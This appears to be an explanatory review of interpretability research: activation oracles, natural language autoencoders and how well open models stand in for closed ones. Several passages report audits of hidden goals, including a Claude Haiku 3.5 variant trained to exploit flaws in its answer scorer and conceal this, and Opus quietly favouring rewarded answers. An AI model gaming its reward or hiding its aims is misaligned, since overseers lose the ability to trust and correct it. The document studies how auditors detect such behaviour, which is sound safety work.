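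A failure means little unless the information is present in the activations. A probe with suitable controls can help establish this. Evaluations should also penalize vague answers. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers from released oracles in one evaluation were too generic to check.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) split the target's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. A language model wrote the questions and was instructed to make them hard to answer from the first part's text. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance.

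For questions about why a model behaved as it did, the labels have to come from experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edit a prompt and measure how often the target's behaviour changes. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the edit shifts the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it shifts it by at most 15. One true claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether the model misstates the function's range. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that describers did no better on this test than a baseline that saw only the transcript.

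### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation from a description cannot show that the description is correct. In their example, a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and gives the state's purpose as softening bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the purpose would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. The loss rewards a description for identifying the state, whether or not it is right about what the state does.

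Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness in replacement models, whose explanations hold for the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it, which matching outputs can't establish. Similarly, a match between an autoencoder's reconstructed vector and the original vector can't establish that its explanation is faithful.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this argument on a released autoencoder. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The autoencoder's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions with one false claim added, it won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from chance. The false claims were about the conversation's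 content, which anyone can check against the transcript, and claims about the model's intentions remain untested.

The best reply is that a description can make predictions about the target, and researchers can test them there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. At the end of the first line, the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, $\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)$, to the target's own activation:

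$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to the new rhyme. The edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse", so a second experiment is more informative. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, and was more effective than a random change to the activation. This edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting them. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

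Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the instructions, and the same intervention would have the same effect. Their objection limits how much one can read into the word "belief", but the description still predicted what happened when researchers changed the target, which a good reconstruction score alone would not guarantee.

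Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers looked for a cause in the training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

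Such checks are hardest for hidden goals and for a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, and detecting these is among the main reasons to build describers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that descriptions mentioned testing less often. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

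### The strongest results so far

The best evidence for describers comes from tests that differ in what was new to the describer:

| Test | Inputs | Target | Planted secret? | Could the describer already know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret words (Karvonen and colleagues; Bauer and colleagues) | New task | Retrained models, new to the describer | Yes | It knew the words, but not which one was secret |
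| Facts about a text's author (Bazzani and Mossing) | New documents | Same model as in training | No | It might infer them from the recovered text |
| Hidden goal (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | New prompts | The model the describer was copied from | Yes | Yes, through the copied weights |

The secret-word test comes closest to meeting Li and colleagues' requirements. Each target had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. In 2026, Bauer and colleagues reported 46.6% accuracy on this task. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy was 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Each target had learned one narrow behaviour, and its secret may be easier to read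 than what a model learns in ordinary training.

Bazzani and Mossing tested knowledge that nobody had planted by asking Qwen3-8B when a book was written, what a writer's native language was and how old a blogger was. For almost all 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself (the input-only baseline). But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either, so the clues were in the text. Qwen may have detected these clues without being able to report them, or the model describing the activations may have learned to make the inference itself.

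The results also support the argument that reconstruction is a poor measure of explanation. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method Qwen used to solve a mathematics problem.

The hidden-goal test is closest to a real audit. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An auditing agent with an autoencoder sometimes discovered the goal without seeing the target's training data. The autoencoder's training text never mentioned the flaws, but both of its parts began as copies of the target, so they inherited the target's knowledge of the flaws.

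The source of the answer may not matter for that audit, because the describer's inherited knowledge came from the target. It would matter if someone retrained the target and reused the describer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders reconstruct the activations of lightly retrained models almost as well as those of the original, which makes reuse convenient. But if retraining had removed the hidden goal, the describer might still report it from its inherited knowledge.

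## What can an open model tell us about a closed frontier model?

Probes, transcoders and describers all need the target's activations, and only the developer of a closed model can record those. Outsiders can only send GPT-6 or Claude a prompt and read the reply. Many researchers therefore study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and assume that what they find also holds for closed ones. For example, a researcher might find the features Llama uses to recognize dangerous requests and conclude that GPT-6 recognizes them in the same way.

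An open model is a surrogate only in a loose sense, because it usually hasn't been trained on the closed model's answers. It has no fit set, so it can't have memorized those answers, and there is no fidelity gap to measure. But the two models may agree only because both are good at the task, as was the case for the independently trained networks in the distillation experiments. Training a copy on the closed model's answers might bring the two closer, but the copy could still compute those answers by different steps.

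### One number from inside a closed model

Chlenski and colleagues measure how well explanations of one language model apply to another. Their method relies on log-probabilities, which some developers return along with a model's answer.

When a language model is about to write a token, its last layer holds a vector $z$ of up to several thousand numbers. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector $u_t$, and the token's logit is $z\cdot u_t$. After the softmax, its log-probability is

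$$\log P(t\mid x)=z\cdot u_t-\log\sum_s e^{z\cdot u_s}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another. If the model has to answer "true" or "false", the difference is

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)=z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}})=z\cdot v$$

This difference is the log-odds. It is positive if the model favours "true", and it moves further from zero as the model becomes more confident. An outsider can calculate it by subtracting two numbers, without seeing $z$ or $v$.

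The log-odds is a linear readout of the final representation $z$, like a linear probe's score. The direction $v$ comes from the model's own output weights, so there is no probe that could learn the answers itself. But $v$ is only one direction among thousands, so two models can have the same log-odds on every question and differ in everything else that $z$ represents.

In practice, Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". This makes the formula approximate, but the combined log-odds stayed very close to those from a single spelling.

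To find out how much a sentence matters, they delete it and query the model again. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the resulting change in log-odds:

$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x_{\setminus i})=\Delta z_i\cdot v=\|\Delta z_i\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z_i,v)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without sentence $i$, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the representation. A positive attribution means the sentence pushed the model towards "true". The formula separates the magnitude of the change, $\|\Delta z_i\|$, from its alignment with $v$, but an outsider can measure only their product.

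### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity, which need different levels of access:

| Level | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution | The two models' attributions for each piece of each prompt | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic | The same internal signal in both models, such as attention to each piece | The inside of both |
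| Cross-level | An internal signal in the surrogate and the target's attributions | The inside of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

For yes-or-no questions, each score is a squared correlation, $r^2$. Cross-level fidelity is the most relevant score for someone studying an open model, because it tests whether a signal inside that model predicts what the closed model depends on.

An invented example shows how prediction and attribution can come apart. Two models read three sentences and have to say whether cars can cross the Alder Bridge:

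1. The Alder Bridge carries the main road over the river.
2. Engineers reopened it to cars in 2019.
3. It has a footpath on the north side.

| Deleted | Target's log-odds | Target's attribution | Surrogate's log-odds | Surrogate's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | | 4.1 | |
| Sentence 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Sentence 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Sentence 3 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

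On the full passage, both models give "true" a probability of about 98%. They also answer "true" after every deletion, so their top-1 answers agree on all four versions of the prompt. But the $r^2$ between their attributions is only 0.04. Someone who studied only the surrogate would report that the target relies on the sentence about the main road, when it relies mostly on the one about the reopening.

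### What eleven models agreed on

The study covered five open models (four sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B) and six hosted models that the researchers could only query. Only three of the hosted models were closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The other three were larger Llama models, whose weights are public.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. In a second experiment, they deleted single words. These are the median scores:

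| Measure | All 55 pairs of models | The 30 pairs of an open and a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Attribution fidelity, sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Prediction fidelity, word experiment | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| Attribution fidelity, single words | 0.168 | 0.130 |

The scores in the right-hand column, which are the ones that matter to an outsider, are lower throughout. For single words, one model's attributions explain only about an eighth of the variation in the other's, so a picture highlighting the words an open model relied on is poor evidence of which words a closed model relied on. Random variation between runs can't explain the low score for words, because the score was nearly as low (0.165) between open models, which give identical results every time.

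Choosing an open model from the same family helped only a little. Median attribution fidelity for sentences was 0.489 within a family and 0.439 across families.

In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues changed the instructions instead of deleting text. They replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives on 400 problems about whether a statement follows from a passage. The average $r^2$ between the models' log-odds rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes in log-odds caused by the new prompts were almost unrelated between models, with an $r^2$ of 0.092. Even between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company, fidelity was 0.840 for predictions but only 0.095 for these changes.

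### Is prediction really easier to match than attribution?

The study's abstract concludes that models that agree on an answer often disagree on why. But the comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is uneven, because the contrast between "true" and "false" questions inflates prediction fidelity, as it did in the earlier example of two models' confidence.

Suppose two models have log-odds that average 6 on questions whose answer is "true" and −6 on the others, with half the questions of each kind. Each model's log-odds vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2, and the two models' variations are unrelated. The $r^2$ between the models' log-odds is then 0.81 over all questions, but 0 among questions with the same answer. The difference between the averages doesn't inflate the agreement between the models' attributions, because each attribution compares a model's log-odds on a question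 with its log-odds on an altered version, so the average for that kind of question cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores on subsets of BoolQ:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
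| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly closes among questions with the same answer, and it reverses among those that both models also get right. If both models correctly answer "true", all their log-odds are positive, and this narrower range of values tends to lower $r^2$. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

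The two scores are therefore not on a common scale, and the difference between them means little. Attribution fidelity is informative by itself. It is about 0.43 to 0.45 both over all questions and within each answer, so the two models share less than half of the variation in their attributions.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. It ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some of this correlation may come from the smallest Qwen model, which agreed poorly with all the others. An outsider who can measure only prediction fidelity can therefore use it to pick the most promising open model, but a high score doesn't show that the model's explanations hold for the target.

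### How low and how high could attribution fidelity be?

A score of 0.451 is hard to interpret without knowing what two models would score if the sentences' content had no effect on either model's attributions. To estimate this noise floor, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text and recalculated $r^2$. It fell to zero when they shuffled freely, and to 0.175 when they shuffled only among pieces with the same role and position, in prompts where each model had given the same answer.

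That agreement comes from the question, because deleting it makes almost any model less sure of its answer, whatever the passage says. If the test includes only sentences from the passage, the floor drops to 0.017 and the observed score is 0.404. The passage-only score is better evidence that models share some sensitivity to content, and it is the fairer number to quote for claims about which evidence a model used.

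The ceiling is below 1 because a hosted model doesn't always give the same log-probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose each measured attribution is a stable signal plus independent noise, and let $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ be the correlations between two runs of the surrogate and between two runs of the target. Then

$$F_{\text{attr}}\le\rho_S\,\rho_T$$

Repeated runs correlated at 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so the ceiling on that pair's score is 0.913, the lowest of any pair. Dividing every pair's score by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

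The repeated runs also revealed a problem specific to closed models. Gemini gave identical results in all five new runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.891. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the shifts to changes in the hosted models. An outsider who validates a surrogate can't be sure that the same product name will refer to the same model a month later.

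Missing data matter more than noise. The hosted models return log-probabilities only for the 19 most likely tokens, so if a model gives "true" nearly all the probability, "false" may not appear at all. Chlenski and colleagues left out such cases, which typically make up a quarter of all deletions for pairs involving GPT-4.1. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median for open and hosted pairs fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They consider the lower figure an artefact, because the filled-in values swamped the real ones. But the 0.404 is also biased, because it excludes the cases in which the closed model is most confident.

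### Attention patterns match but explain little

Researchers with an open model usually want to look at its internal signals, the most familiar of which is attention. Attention to each piece of the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers, was very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model attended to much the same text as the larger ones.

Yet attention in an open model explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Two other ways of combining attention across heads and layers explained at most 0.3%. So a researcher could find nearly the same attention pattern in every open model tested and still know almost nothing about which sentences push a closed model towards its answer.

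The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention because attributions can be positive or negative, while attention is never negative. Attention might show how much a sentence matters but not the direction of its effect. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, average attention explained about 20% of the variation over the whole prompt, but only 14% for passage sentences, and 11% after they corrected for sentence length.

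The size of the change in the surrogate's representation was a better predictor of the size of another model's attributions. It explained 42.5% of the variation on passage sentences. Over the whole prompt it explained only 10.8%, because deleting an instruction changes the representation a lot but hardly affects the answer.

Chlenski and colleagues call the overall pattern an access-validity inversion, in which some signals that require access to a model's internals are stable across models but uninformative, while deleting text, which requires no such access, measures what the answer depends on. This comparison favors attribution, because the effect being predicted is that of deleting text. Deleting sentences would be a poor way to find out which attention head copies a name.

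A popular reason for trusting open models is the 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and others that different networks converge on a shared representation of the world. If so, a mechanism in one capable model would probably have a counterpart in another. Chlenski and colleagues found little agreement between models on alignment, with a median $r^2$ of 0.201, and take this as a sign that models represent the same evidence in different ways. They concede that low scores may not mean a deep difference, since networks can arrange the same operations differently. On passage sentences, the open models' attributions agreed more (0.394) than their alignments did (0.137), so models can respond similarly to a sentence even when this measure of their internal changes differs.

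### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average over all questions hides cases in which an open model is a good guide. Chlenski and colleagues looked for these with Qwen 2.5 14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each question, they calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on its most important passage sentence, which they call support:

$$\text{support}(x)=\max_i\ \Delta\ell_i\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x))$$

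Support is high if deleting one sentence greatly weakens the answer. It depends only on the surrogate, so an outsider can calculate it without querying the target. The researchers then checked how often both models had the same most influential sentence:

| Method of naming GPT-4o's most influential sentence | Success |
|---|---|
| Qwen, on the third of questions with the highest support | 82% |
| Qwen, on the other two-thirds | 47% |
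| Choosing the sentence that shares most words with the question, top third | 63% |
| Choosing at random, top third | 29% |

The same split worked for the other five hosted models, with success rates of 76% to 86% on the top third and 43% to 53% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well as Qwen.

The 82% looks less impressive next to the 63% from counting shared words, which requires no model. Agreement between hosted models provides a control for shared competence. On Qwen's top third, two hosted models typically agreed on the top sentence 78% of the time. Qwen therefore predicts GPT-4o's top sentence about as well as another hosted model would, probably because these passages state the answer in one sentence and any competent reader would rely on it. The explanation may still be correct, but it contains little that is specific to GPT-4o.

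The results for mistakes support this reading. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, they shared a top sentence on 66% to 80% of the high-support questions. When the hosted model was wrong but Qwen was right, the rate fell to between 40% and 49%, no higher than on low-support questions. Auditors often want to explain a closed model's mistakes, and a surrogate is little help with mistakes it doesn't make itself.

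The surrogate's confidence could not replace support as a predictor of agreement. Qwen matched the hosted models' top sentence on 57% of the questions in its most confident third and on 61% of the rest. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence. This is common when the answer is "false", because a passage often implies that something is untrue by not mentioning it, which leaves no sentence to delete. The surrogate answered "true" on between 82% and 86% of the high-support questions. High support helped much less on questions it answered "false".

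### What the study leaves open

All these tests had a fixed set of possible answers. Chlenski and colleagues don't cover open-ended writing, which is most of what people use language models for, because it has no single pair of tokens to compare. They also didn't test the interventions most common on open models, such as replacing activations or adding a feature. Outsiders can't perform these interventions on a closed model, so whether a circuit in Qwen has a counterpart in GPT-4o remains untested.

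BoolQ dates from 2019, and any of the models may have seen its questions in training. That could make them agree more on BoolQ than they would on new questions.

The hosted models are also several generations old. The study includes no Claude or GPT-5 models because Chlenski and colleagues found that these don't expose log-probabilities. That finding is slightly too broad for the GPT-5 family, since *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

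### What outsiders can measure on current models

AI developers have since made this kind of test harder. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, API users have to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore provide no log-probabilities. The documentation of AI SDK, a third-party programming library, instead lists log-probabilities as unsupported on GPT-6 and later models. Where log-probabilities are available, they describe the model with its reasoning off, and that version may depend on different parts of the prompt than the one most people use.

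Google promoted log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them. Dong (2025) announced them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, claiming that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe the capabilities of Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, at some length but don't list log-probabilities. Neon also rejects requests for minimal thinking.

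Anthropic lets developers query Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, requesting log-probabilities this way has no effect. These queries don't return Claude's reasoning either. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the reasoning, but the summary may omit the step an auditor is looking for.

Without log-probabilities, an outsider can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works if the model is unsure. If deleting a sentence lowers the share of "true" answers from 90% to 80%, about 200 answers with the sentence and 200 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the change. But GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceeded 30, and even at log-odds of 10, the less likely answer appears only about once in 22,000 replies. If a deletion lowered the log-odds from 20 to 10, which is a large effect,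 thousands of replies would probably show no change.

Reasoning also changes what the measurement means. The log-odds formula still holds when a model writes "true" or "false", but by then $z$ also depends on the reasoning the model has written. Deleting a sentence can change that reasoning, which may also vary between runs. The outsider then has to average over many runs, and the result is the sentence's total effect on the answer rather than its effect on one representation.

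Some explanations can be tested using only the closed model's replies. Suppose a researcher finds that an open model refuses chemistry questions because they contain certain words, not because they are dangerous. The researcher can remove those words from harmless questions, add them to others, and count how often the closed model refuses. If the refusals change as predicted, the claim about which words matter no longer depends on evidence from the open model, though the claim that a particular feature inside the closed model detects those words still does.

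Developers can test such claims on their own models, and Anthropic has published some of the results, including the match rate of its replacement model and the reconstruction scores of its natural language autoencoders. Both predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Outsiders can't repeat either test on Claude without its activations.
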